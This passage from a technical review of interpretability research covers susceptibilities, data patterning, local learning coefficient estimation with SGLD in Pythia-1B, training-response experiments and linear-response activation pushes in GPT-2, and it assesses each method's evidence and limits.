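The induction component accounts for only 1.83% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.39% in layer 1, partly because PCA also counts differences between tokens that affect all heads alike. The uniform component captures these shared differences, which don't distinguish one head from another. Without it, the induction component accounts for about 39% of the remaining variance in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1. Its standard deviation is still only about 14% of the uniform component's in layer 0 and 6% in layer 1, so a modest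 error that differed between heads could hide it.

Part of the uniform component may come from the estimator itself. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Baker and colleagues compute the average of the product from a run in which only the head's weights move, but they take the token's average loss from a run in which all the weights move. This average loss is the same for every head, so it adds the same pattern to every column of the matrix. The pattern is probably largest for tokens that the model usually predicts with confidence, since disturbing all the weights raises their loss the most. These tokens include word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, which are the ones with positive scores on the uniform component.

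This also makes the sign of a raw value hard to interpret. Wang and Murfet (2026) point out in *Patterning* that the raw susceptibilities to induction patterns are positive for all heads. Taken literally, this would mean that the induction heads suppress the patterns they are known to predict. The signs make sense only relative to other tokens and heads.

To check their results, Baker and colleagues drew ten new samples of 20,000 tokens from each source and found that the components changed little. This tested sensitivity to the choice of tokens but not to the noise in SGLD. They also compared each head's response to a whole data source with the average of its responses to single tokens, and found a correlation of 0.958. Because they had mixed in only 10% of the new source, the token averages should have been 10 times as large as the source responses. The fitted slope was 9.79.

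Averaging the token-level values can mislead because large positive and negative responses can cancel. For one layer 0 head on ordinary web pages, the positive values added up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000, so the head's overall response was close to zero. A single token can also have two typical values. The same head tended to suppress "to" as an ordinary word in scientific papers and to express it inside the mathematical typesetting command for an arrow.

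### Almost no correlation with ablation

If a head helps to predict a token, removing the head should raise the loss on that token. Baker and colleagues tested whether susceptibilities track this effect. For each of two heads, they set the head's output to zero and recorded the change in loss on each token in computer code and mathematics problems. The correlation between this change and the susceptibilities was negligible for all four combinations of head and data source. They also found no consistent relation between the susceptibilities and a head's direct effect on the logits, which can be calculated from its output weights.

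They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain information that ablation misses. For one head and a passage of legal text, for example, repeated sequences stood out clearly in the susceptibilities but not in the ablation results. The two methods do differ a lot, since ablation removes the head completely while SGLD disturbs its weights slightly, but pure noise would also be uncorrelated with ablation. The induction component is better evidence against noise, because it recurred across seeds and matched heads that earlier researchers had identified partly through ablation. Susceptibilities and ablation therefore agree roughly on what this circuit does, but not on how much a head affects a given token, which is the effect that matters for a fragile decision.

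### Susceptibilities during training and in a larger model

Each token has one susceptibility per head, and these values can serve as its coordinates in space. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker, Gordon and Murfet, 2025) plotted these points at different stages of training with UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional data into a picture while keeping neighbouring points together as far as possible. The points developed into an elongated body, whose parts the researchers described in anatomical terms. According to Wang and Murfet, the body grew thicker from back to belly as the induction circuit formed, and the induction component's share of the variance rose noticeably at the same time. A "fin" also formed from spaces and line breaks that followed long runs of other spaces.

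Wang and Murfet tested whether the fin depended on the training data. They collapsed runs of spaces into single spaces throughout the training text and trained a new model. When they measured it on the original text, the fin had smeared out and its points had moved towards the tail. They then tried to create a new fin by replacing half of the closing curly brackets in the data with runs of up to 50 brackets. A model trained on this data had a fin for brackets, ordered by the number of preceding brackets. But they measured this model on the modified text, which contains long runs of brackets that ordinary text lacks. Measuring the original model on that text would show how much of the fin came from training.

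Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for groups of tokens without relying on pictures. They measured 780,000 tokens from 13 parts of the Pile in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. After removing the uniform component, they linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for sets with many links inside and few leading out. This gave 510 clusters, including one of exponents of 2 in mathematical expressions and one of commas in lists of email addresses. The same symbol could belong to several clusters depending on its use. For example, asterisks for multiplication were separate from asterisks for emphasis.

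Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by breaking next-token probabilities into "modes", which are recurring reasons for one token to follow a context. A token's susceptibility vector is then the sum of the model's responses to the modes, each weighted by how strongly that mode applies to the token. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have vectors that lie close together, provided the model has learned to respond to those reasons. This explanation remains a hypothesis because calculating the modes would require knowing the true probability of every continuation in the data.

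Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to describe a model's activations as sums of a few recurring patterns, called features. Half of the 510 clusters matched a sparse autoencoder feature from Pythia-70M, a model five times as large. The clusters also stayed coherent in measurements of the same tokens in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is good evidence that many of the clusters are not just artefacts of one small network. But a cluster shows only that the heads respond similarly to a set of tokens. A model can respond similarly to two prompts even if it gives one answer a high probability on the first and splits the probability among several answers on the second.

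Susceptibilities can be tested on simple machines whose internal structure is fully known. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 38,019 finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. All the automata gave the same answers on a set of test strings, but those in which accepted and rejected strings pass through entirely separate states formed their own large cluster. Susceptibilities can therefore distinguish systems that behave identically on a test. Murfet is a co-author of all the susceptibility studies described so far, so replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

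### A mouse that learns to find cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, applied susceptibilities to networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each network controls a mouse on an 11 by 11 grid and earns a reward when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and can be anywhere in the rest. Regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the network earns, replaces the loss. The experiment changes the training data by making one starting position slightly more common.

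These networks usually learn in three phases. At first the mouse moves up or left at random, later it heads for the top-left corner, and finally it goes straight to the cheese wherever it is. In the first phase, the network's choices did not yet depend on the position of the cheese, but the susceptibilities already distinguished one group of starting positions from the others. In these positions, the cheese is one cell from the corner along one wall and the mouse is on the other wall that meets at that corner, so a mouse that moves only up and left ends in the corner, one cell from the cheese.

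The researchers suspected that these near misses help the network reach the final phase, so they removed them from training. Only 67 of 100 networks then reached the final phase, compared with 89 of 100 after removing a control group of other positions and 96 of 105 with nothing removed. The difference of 22 percentage points between the two removals is too large to attribute to chance, and it supports the idea that susceptibilities can identify influential training data before any effect appears in behaviour. However, people might have guessed without susceptibilities that near misses would be useful, so a control group chosen by intuition would be a harder test.

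When the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, the task no longer favoured any direction. Yet in 79% of 101 networks, the susceptibilities distinguished one or two of the four possible directions from the cheese to the mouse. These directions differed between networks. Elliott and colleagues call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, the term physicists use when a cold magnet becomes magnetised up or down although nothing favours either direction.

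In activation steering tests, it was harder on average to steer the mouse away from a direction that the susceptibilities had singled out than from the others. This matters for fragile decisions because a measurement based on weights and data predicted how well choices would withstand a push on the activations. The result is an average over groups of positions in a small game, and it doesn't identify individual positions where the mouse is close to choosing differently.

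Another result from Elliott and colleagues supports the theoretical point that a large susceptibility is not a sign of fragility. The networks' choices hardly changed during the final phase, but the overall size of the susceptibilities fell by a factor of 7 on average across ten runs. They conclude that training was simplifying how the network represented a fixed policy.

### Patterning: choosing data from the response

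If the response matrix describes how data shape a network, researchers should be able to choose a change in the network and use the matrix to calculate which data would produce that change. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They then train new networks on the altered data, which makes this the strongest test of the method so far.

Let μ be the list of average observables, one for each head, and let h be the list of extra weights given to the training tokens. For small changes, and ignoring a constant factor,

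dμ = χ dh, so dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ is the response matrix arranged with heads as rows, and χ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. This picks the smallest reweighting that produces the desired change, if any reweighting can. The answer is simple if the desired change lies along a single principal component. One reweights each token in proportion to its score on that component.

Wang and Murfet used this rule to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They multiplied the loss on tokens with strongly negative scores on the induction component by 0, 1, 2 or 4, left the loss on tokens with positive scores unchanged, and interpolated the multiplier for tokens with scores in between. They trained four models at each setting for about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the circuit normally forms. They measured the circuit with a standard score for how much a head attends to the token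 that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns ended up about ten times smaller than in the unmodified models. With multipliers of 2 and 4, the circuit formed earlier and the score ended up higher. Wang and Murfet plot the speed-up but don't give it in training steps. The unmodified models usually had one induction head, sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

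The intervention had side effects. With a multiplier of 0, the responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat, and every multiplier other than 1 raised the loss on ordinary text. The induction component's share of the variance was also a poor measure of the circuit's strength. In the models that Wang and Murfet examined, the share was 2.96% without modification and, as expected, lower with a multiplier of 0 (0.98%). But it was also lower with a multiplier of 4 (2.16%), where the circuit was strongest.

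All of these results went in the predicted direction, but the prediction is not very surprising, because a model that isn't rewarded for continuing repeated sequences is unlikely to learn to do so. Searching the text for repeated pairs could have selected nearly the same tokens. Comparing the susceptibilities with that simpler method would show whether they add anything.

### Choosing between two rules for brackets

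Their other experiment is more informative because the result was harder to guess. Small transformers learned to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data excluded incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A model could therefore answer every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets of each kind. Models trained on the same data learned different rules. Testing a model on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that counts accepts them.

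To predict which rule training would favour, Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a solution. Nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount of the minimum occupy a certain volume, and halving that amount divides the volume by about 2 to the power of the LLC. A solution with a lower LLC has more of this volume around it, so it gets more probability in a Bayesian posterior. If two solutions fit n examples equally well and their LLCs differ by 0.5, the one with the lower LLC is roughly √n times more probable, or about 450 times for 200,000 examples.

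Multiplying the average of the loss observable by nβ gives an estimate of the LLC, so the susceptibility to a training string shows whether more strings like it would raise or lower a solution's LLC. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities to 1,024 strings in models that had learned each rule and looked for the strings with the largest gaps between the two. Strings that mainly raised the LLC of the nesting rule tended to be correctly nested apart from two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". Those that mainly raised the LLC of the counting rule were harder to describe. Among these, they focused on strings whose bracket counts differed by two and in which closing brackets outnumbered opening ones for much of the string's length. They generated thousands of new strings of each kind, substituted them for other incorrect strings in the training data, and trained 100 models on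 each version.

| Training data | Effect on LLC | Average accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | rose for the nesting rule, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | fell for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 models learned to count. This is a strong result because both rules classify the added strings identically, and the susceptibilities had predicted which rule would become less common. With more almost-equal strings, more models learned the nesting rule, as predicted, but for a different reason. Wang and Murfet had expected the counting rule's LLC to rise, but both LLCs fell. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear prediction. Correctly predicting the final outcome therefore doesn't confirm every step of the theory.

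The researchers also chose the strings partly by judgement. The most extreme strings favouring the nesting rule were correctly nested, but they couldn't see what these strings had in common, so they used incorrect strings that were nearly as extreme. A set of randomly chosen strings, repeated just as often, would be a useful control.

Neither experiment tested the full inverse of the response matrix, which is the least reliable part of the method. Elliott and Murfet show that inverting the matrix multiplies an error in a component's strength by one over that strength squared. Based on the shares of variance for all 16 heads together, this factor is about 43 times as large for the induction component as for the uniform one, and about 400 times as large for the fifth component. They recommend a modified inverse that damps weak components but introduces some bias. Computation is another obstacle,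 since collecting the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much of it as training the model.

### From a head's role to a single choice

The experiments above measure the average loss, but the covariance formula works for any observable. Using the loss on a single test example gives a Bayesian influence function, which replaces the inverse Hessian in the classical influence function with a covariance. It shows which predictions respond to a piece of data, whereas a structural susceptibility shows which parts of the network respond.

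For a fragile decision, the natural observable is the logit difference m between two candidate answers to one prompt. Elliott and colleagues note that functions of a model's activations or action probabilities could also serve as observables, but without the link to the LLC. If two rows of the response matrix share a context but end in different answers, subtracting the second answer's row from the first's gives Cov(φ, m) for each head, provided that all the averages come from the same sampling run. A large value means that disturbing the head changes the overall loss and this choice together.

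Even then, one has to compare the covariance with the margin, because two decisions can have the same covariance and very different margins. A head can also strongly affect a single choice without changing the average loss much, and an observable based on average loss will largely miss that effect.

The identity limits how far a change in the data can move a margin. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so to first order the shift is at most nβh times the standard deviation of the margin over the sampled weights times that of ΔL, the extra loss on the new data. Suppose nβ is 30, the new data make up 10% of the total (h = 0.1), and the standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.1. The margin can then move by at most 0.006, too little to reverse a decision with a margin of 0.5. Researchers could therefore use one set of weight samples to rank many decisions by how exposed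 they are to changes in the data, though only retraining can show whether the ranking is right.

Retraining would require many copies of the model. In the bracket experiment, models trained on the same original data followed different rules, and the susceptibilities predicted how the proportion of models following each rule would shift rather than what any one model would do.

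## Checks of weight-based measurements against ablation and continued training

Two studies from November 2026 tested weight-based measurements against other evidence. The first compared the shape of the loss around each component of a language model with the effect of ablating that component. The second disturbed training, let it continue, and measured the response, which susceptibilities leave out. Neither study calculated susceptibilities, but the first examined the sampling method used to estimate them.

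The first is from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), who studied Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Its developers released 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The model has 144 components, with eight attention heads and one MLP in each of its 16 layers.

### The local learning coefficient

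Ji and colleagues started from the local learning coefficient (LLC), the measure that Wang and Murfet used to predict which bracket rule training would favour. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined it through V(ε), the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that affects only the slowly varying logarithm. In a bowl-shaped minimum, the loss grows as u² with distance u along each direction, so the range of u that keeps it below ε is proportional to √ε, and each direction adds ½ to λ. A direction in which the loss grows as u⁴ adds ¼, and a flat one adds nothing. If the loss is (u + v)², it constrains only the sum of the two weights, so λ is ½.

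For a bowl with curvatures μᵢ, the usual estimate from the local posterior, nβ(⟨L⟩ − L(w₀)), equals

½ Σ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ),

where γ again sets how tightly the posterior holds the weights in place. Take two weights with curvatures 100 and 1. If nβ is 100 times γ, the estimate is 0.995, close to the true LLC of 1. If nβ is a thousandth of γ, the estimate is 0.046, and nearly all of it comes from the stiffer weight. The same formula therefore counts constrained directions at one setting and adds up their curvatures at another.

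Making a component's output ten times as sensitive to a weight multiplies the curvature by 100 but leaves the LLC at ½, because the number of constraints has not changed. So there is no general reason to expect the true LLC to rank components as ablation does, by how much the model depends on them. The sum of the curvatures is a more plausible measure of that dependence.

### A circuit for matching brackets

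Ji and colleagues needed a mechanism they could identify without this geometry. They chose bracket matching, in which the model reads a string of nested brackets and must predict the right type of closing bracket. At positions where a closing bracket comes next, Pythia-1B's top prediction is correct only 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal continuations too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

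Researchers used ablation, activation patching and related methods to assign 26 components to a five-stage circuit. The early components encode the brackets and track which ones are still open. Later ones read the type of bracket that needs closing, convert it into the matching closing bracket, and adjust the final prediction.

In a test of the circuit on new strings, removing the part of the activations that represents the open brackets, from the components that write it, lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that the model uses the bracket information, which being able to read it out of the activations would not show on its own.

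### Curvature and the effect of ablation

Ji and colleagues measured the Fisher trace of every component at every checkpoint. This is half the sum of the Fisher matrix's curvatures over all directions of the component's weights, and it measures how sensitive the predictions are to random disturbances of those weights. They used only disturbances that nearly preserved the predictions, meaning that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was at most 0.02 and accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. They measured the ablation effect by setting the component's output to zero and computing the same kind of divergence.

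Changes in a component's Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints tended to accompany changes in its ablation effect. After adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the median rank correlation between these changes was 0.51 across components, and the correlation was positive for 97% of them. With the same adjustment, the correlation between the levels of the Fisher trace and the ablation effect was only 0.15.

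Most of the 0.51 correlation comes from a trend that the whole model shares. When the researchers replaced each component's own ablation history with the median history of all 144, the correlation was still 0.50. It was 0.26 when they used the history of a randomly chosen other component. A component's own history correlated more strongly than the typical mismatched one in 82% of cases, so some of the association is specific to the component. But someone monitoring Fisher traces during training would mostly learn when the model as a whole was becoming more or less sensitive.

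Another of their experiments helps explain this. They built hybrid models with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one, and used them to divide each change in a component's Fisher trace among its causes. On average, the component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change. Earlier parts of the network, which determine the component's input, accounted for 35%, and the rest of the network, mostly later layers that read its output, for 44%.

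A more specific push predicted the effect of ablation much better. Ji and colleagues multiplied a component's whole output by 1 + g, where g is a small number, and measured the curvature of the divergence at g = 0. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect, and of only 0.12 with the model-wide trend. Once they took the curvature into account, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with ablation. This isn't very surprising, since ablation is the same push with g = −1, but it shows that a tiny push can predict the relative effect of a very large one, provided that both act in the same direction. A random change to the two million weights in one head mostly acts in other directions.

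At the final checkpoint, the researchers also ranked all 144 components by an LLC estimate, which they obtained with a slower sampler that corrects its own errors. The results depended heavily on the text and on how they measured distances between weights:

| How the disturbance scales | Correlation with ablation, synthetic brackets | Correlation with ablation, natural text |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the typical weight in each matrix | 0.64 | 0.16 |
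| Equal for every weight | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The first row was the researchers' main analysis. In that analysis, the correlation on synthetic brackets was 0.80 among MLPs and 0.51 among heads, while on natural text it was slightly negative among heads. The natural text contained only 177 scored brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for it. The two rows differ in the overall size of the disturbance as well as in the convention used. Even so, the fall from 0.64 to 0.16 is weak evidence that the method fails on natural text, because a different convention gives 0.56.

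The LLC estimates in the main analysis also had a rank correlation of at least 0.997 with the Fisher trace, a measure of curvature. At these settings, sampling added almost no information about the ranking beyond what the Fisher trace provided.

These results don't conflict with the negligible correlation that Baker and colleagues found between susceptibilities and ablation. They compared the two measures token by token for a given head, whereas Ji and colleagues compared components by their average importance for a task.

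Measurements of single components can also miss redundancy. At training step 32,000, removing any one of the eight heads in the first layer had little effect on the margin between the correct closing bracket and an incorrect one. The eight separate effects added up to only 0.08, but removing all eight heads together reduced the margin by 2.80, from 3.55. During training, the sum of the heads' Fisher traces followed the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71 for changes) but not their joint effect (0.03). A decision can therefore change little when any one component is perturbed and still depend heavily on the group.

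Ji and colleagues found a measure of how pairs of components interact that correlates weakly with the part of a joint ablation's effect that the separate ablations don't explain. The correlation was about 0.16, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

### How far SGLD moves the weights

Most LLC and susceptibility estimates come from SGLD. If nothing pulls the weights back, SGLD's noise makes them move in a random walk. After s steps with noise of variance ε, each weight has typically moved by √(εs). For 160 steps with ε = 0.000025, this is 0.063, more than twice the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B.

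Ji and colleagues tested several settings on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints. They ran two sampling chains (independent sequences of steps) in each of these 24 cases.

| Settings | Movement relative to typical weight | Chains that preserved the predictions | Full model's loss (originally 1.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own first sweep: nβ = 1.77, γ at most 0.1 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
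| Standard: nβ = 636, γ = 100, step size 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, step size 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Very tight: γ = 10⁶, step size 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

In the first row, the noise destroyed the model. Its loss of 10.56 is about what it would get by assigning equal probability to all 50,304 tokens. In the second row, the loss fell below its original value because the gradient steps trained the model on the bracket strings. This made the LLC estimate, which should be positive, negative in almost every case.

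This second problem comes partly from the task. Pythia-1B learned from general text, so its weights are not at a minimum of the loss on bracket strings, and that loss can still fall. Susceptibility studies of language models usually sample with general text like the training data, which should reduce the problem. Using general text would not reduce the movement, however, because noise caused nearly all of it.

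The settings in the last row kept the weights close to their trained values, but the pull toward those values was so strong that the loss had almost no influence on the draws. The draws were essentially Gaussian noise around the trained weights, which is what the γ term would produce by itself, so their spread does not measure softness. The losses at those draws still contain information, but the LLC estimate reduces to the Fisher trace times a known constant, and one can calculate the trace without a sampler.

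There might be a useful range between these extremes, where the weights stay close and the loss still shapes their distribution. Ji and colleagues looked for this range with a sampler that uses the gradient and rejects bad steps. The sampler worked at moderate inverse temperatures, but the draws there still looked like Gaussian noise. At an nβ of 100,000 or more, where the loss should start to affect the draws, the chains failed standard reliability tests.

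They could still calculate what a sampler should find under the bowl approximation by estimating the curvatures directly. The count of constrained directions kept growing as nβ increased, with no sign of levelling off, because the curvatures range continuously from large to nearly zero. For these components, there may be no natural boundary between constrained and free directions. If so, any finite LLC estimate depends on the researcher's choice of nβ.

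### What this means for susceptibilities

A susceptibility is a covariance over the same kind of draws, so if the noise has wrecked the model, the covariance describes the wrecked model. The covariance can also mislead if the chain hasn't settled, because any two losses that rise together over a run will have a positive covariance, even if the head in question has nothing to do with the token. In the first sweep, the loss was still rising between the first and second halves of the recorded draws in 90.5% of cases. If the pull is very tight, the covariance describes a model whose weights are all artificially held in place, which is a poor guide to retraining.

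None of this shows that published susceptibilities are wrong. Baker and colleagues used a much smaller model and different settings. The induction circuit they recovered in four models, and Wang and Murfet's successful predictions about bracket rules, are evidence that the covariances are useful even if the samples didn't come from the intended distribution. There is less such evidence for models with a billion parameters or more, so sampling quality matters more for them.

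Step sizes also vary a lot between studies. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes susceptibilities for a nine-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores other models' answers), using a step size of 10⁻⁷. This is a hundredth of the smaller standard step size that Ji and colleagues tested, so noise alone would need about 100 times as many steps to move the weights as far.

People who use these samplers have several other answers, though most of their work predates the Pythia-1B study. One is to use a better version of SGLD. Ji and colleagues tested the plain version, which gives every weight the same step size. RMSProp preconditioning reduces the step and the noise for weights whose recent gradients have been large, so a steep direction doesn't force tiny steps for the other weights. Gordon and colleagues used a preconditioned sampler for their clusters, and *Bayesian Influence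 Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that preconditioning gives better results over a wider range of settings.

The best test of this answer is *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), which compared five samplers on deep linear networks. These networks multiply their input by a series of matrices with nothing nonlinear in between. Mathematicians can calculate their exact LLC, so the samplers' estimates can be checked against it. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD was the most accurate, and the samplers recovered useful information in networks with up to about 100 million parameters.

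Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that existing proofs of SGLD's convergence mostly assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly away from the minimum, which is false even for deep linear networks with two or more layers. They call the samplers' local success an open theoretical problem. In the forum discussion *We have pretty robust measurements of complexity of algorithms from SLT*, one participant objected to a similar check because its only large models were deep linear networks, which are weak evidence about large nonlinear ones. The objection is reasonable, because a transformer's loss could have features that no linear network's loss has.

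Another answer is to compare the estimates with something measurable in real language models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated LLCs for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and then compressed the models, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits. Models with larger LLC estimates tended to be harder to compress, and for much of training the relationship was close to linear. They present this as an independent check, since nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. But rounding the weights also disturbs them, so the two measures could agree even if the estimate were far from the true LLC. The check also concerns whole models, while susceptibilities require accurate covariances for individual heads.

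Researchers can also screen their settings, as Hitchcock and colleagues do by rejecting those where the loss spikes or doesn't level off during sampling, successive draws are too similar, or independent chains settle at different values. These rules would probably have excluded the sweep in which the loss kept rising. They wouldn't exclude a chain that settles far from the trained weights, so reporting how far the weights moved and how much the predictions changed would help. Snikkers and colleagues also calibrated their sampler against NUTS, a more accurate method, which was possible because their system was a small automaton.

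Some researchers treat nβ as a choice of resolution. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* describes this view, in which different values show the loss at different scales and none is uniquely correct. This is reasonable, but it means that results at different settings are not directly comparable. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) gives an example in which SGLD could not distinguish slight curvature from none. The LLC estimate rose smoothly as the curvature increased, although the true value changes abruptly as soon as there is any curvature.

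### Continuing training after a push

In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong Xuan Khanh tested whether a network responds to a push the same way each time training continues. The network was a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 97, where 90 + 10 gives 3.

The push was a pulse of weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Khanh tripled it for 200 steps and then restored it. A second copy continued from the same checkpoint without the pulse, using the same batches of data. The response was the difference between the two copies' test losses, on a logarithmic scale, 500 steps after the checkpoint.

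Khanh repeated this three times, with different batches, for each of 114 checkpoints from 20 training runs. If the response belongs to the checkpoint, the three repeats should agree with one another better than different checkpoints do. The measure of this was

ρ = (variance between checkpoints) / (variance between checkpoints + variance between repeats).

The variance was 0.1334 between checkpoints and 0.0094 between repeats, so differences between checkpoints made up 0.934 of the total. The pulse's effect on the test loss typically differed by a factor of about 2.3 between checkpoints and about 1.25 between repeats. The between-checkpoint share fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, because differences between repeats grew faster than differences between checkpoints. The response to a pulse is therefore a real property of this network's training state, but chance soon obscures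 it. Khanh used only one size of pulse, so the experiment doesn't show whether the response is proportional to the pulse's size.

### Predicting a response and matching two networks

Khanh then asked whether one could predict this response from the network without running the experiment. For each checkpoint, Khanh calculated fifteen descriptors of the weights, activations and optimiser state. Three ordinary quantities (the overall size of the weights, the training loss and the test loss) explained about 90% of the variance in most descriptors. The unexplained part of the descriptors still predicted which checkpoints within a run would respond more or less than that run's average, with a correlation of 0.33 to 0.46 on runs left out of the fit.

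The harder task was to match each checkpoint with one that would respond similarly, taken from a run with a different random seed and a different level of weight decay. Adding the descriptors to the three ordinary quantities reduced the average mismatch in response by 16.1%.

Most of this apparent improvement probably came from giving the method more ways to use information it already had. Khanh compared the real descriptors with placebos, made by keeping the part of each descriptor that the ordinary quantities predict and shuffling the rest between runs. Shuffling destroys any link between that remainder and a particular checkpoint's response. The median improvement with the placebos was 12.9%, and 30 of 100 placebos did at least as well as the real descriptors.

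Prediction can work within a run but fail across runs. Suppose a descriptor equals the response plus 5 in one run and the response minus 5 in another. Within each run, deviations from the average predict the response perfectly. But if we match two checkpoints, one from each run, because both have a descriptor of 6, their responses are 1 and 11. Matching can fail even without an offset. If one descriptor tracks the response and the other fourteen vary widely for unrelated reasons, a predictor can learn to ignore the fourteen, but an overall measure of similarity will depend mostly on them.

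The test behind the negative result could have detected a strong signal shared across runs, but it might have missed one as weak as the signal actually present. When Khanh added an artificial signal to the descriptors, the test detected it only once it was about 7.7 times as strong as the real one. The descriptor results also come from a single dataset that Khanh had used to design the analysis, and from a task whose training dynamics are unusually regular.

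Khanh's descriptors did not include susceptibilities. Susceptibilities identified the induction circuit across different seeds, but recognising a similar circuit in two models is easier than showing that both models would respond alike to further training. To show that, one would have to match models by their susceptibilities, apply the same push to each, and compare the results with a placebo like Khanh's. As an alternative, Khanh suggests describing a network by its measured responses to several pushes and testing whether these predict its response to a new one.

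## Experiments that push activations to find directions that change a choice

We can test whether a decision is fragile by pushing on the trained model's activations. Each push takes only one run of the model, so this needs much less compute than retraining the model many times.

### Predicting how far a choice is from flipping

Let R be the residual-stream vector at the layer and token position we push, and let y be the logit difference. The activation sensitivity is a = ∂y/∂R, which is the earlier vector s restricted to that layer and position. As before, the shortest push that flips the choice points opposite to a, and its predicted length is the margin divided by the length of a.

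If the margin is 2 and the gradient a has length 0.5, the choice should flip after a push of length 4 along the gradient. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a typical random direction in that space has only 1/√768 of its length, or about 3.6%, along the gradient. A push in such a direction should therefore flip the choice only at a length of about 111, and half of all random directions strengthen the favoured answer instead. An experimenter who tried random pushes of length 10 would wrongly conclude that the choice was robust.

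These distances assume that y keeps changing in proportion to the push. If the response stops being linear at a push of 2, the margin has only fallen to 1 by then. The gradient still shows which directions matter most for small pushes, but it can't predict the push at which the choice flips, which could be 2.5 or 10, or the choice might never flip.

### Linear-response tests in GPT-2

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez tested how far the linear range extends in GPT-2-type models. They treat the residual stream as a physical field that varies across layers and token positions, and each push as a source in that field. At the final token after layer 7, they added two directions, separately and together, at a range of strengths. They checked whether the response grew in proportion to the push and whether the two separate responses summed to the joint one (superposition). Both relative errors were mostly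 below 0.20 over the range shown. The main exceptions were very weak pushes, where dividing by a response close to zero inflates the error. A 20% error in the slope would move the flip in the example above from 4 to somewhere between 3.3 and 5.

That test covered one site, but Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also compared predicted and measured responses across many layers, positions and directions. The predictions broadly matched the measurements. The response followed the predicted line closely at some sites but bent strongly away from it at others as the push grew. The length of a also varied widely across sites, with most of the sensitivity concentrated at a limited number of them.

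A push at one site also changes the activations at later layers and positions. These changes were largest near the source and spread as they moved through the layers. When the prompt repeated the same kind of sentence, the response peaked at the same interval as the repetition.

In physics, a Green function describes the response at one place to a push at another. In a transformer, it is a block of the Jacobian, so the chain rule implies that the response from layer 2 to layer 10 equals the response from 2 to 6 followed by the response from 6 to 10. To test this, the researchers took the linear response at an intermediate layer, added it to an undisturbed run at the same layer, and compared the later activations with those from the original push. The error was lowest for pushes of intermediate strength and rose for strong ones. The test is less demanding than it sounds, because the residual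 vectors at one layer determine everything that follows. Adding the exact disturbance would therefore reproduce the later response perfectly, so the error mainly measures nonlinearity in the layers before the intermediate one.

The experiment closest to a real decision used 20 pairs of countries. For one pair, the researchers subtracted the final-token activation for "The capital of Spain is" from the one for "The capital of France is", and added the difference to the Spain run. At every strength they tested, the gradient closely predicted the change in the logit difference between "Paris" and "Madrid". Adding the whole difference also moved the new capital up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, often to first place in GPT-2 medium.

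However, they made these predictions at layer 10 of GPT-2 small, whose last layer is layer 11. With only one layer of nonlinear processing left, a linear prediction had a good chance of working. The same kind of push had little effect on the answer at early layers, and its effect rose sharply near the end of the network. The result is good evidence that the gradient works late in a model, but it provides little evidence about pushes that have to pass through many layers.

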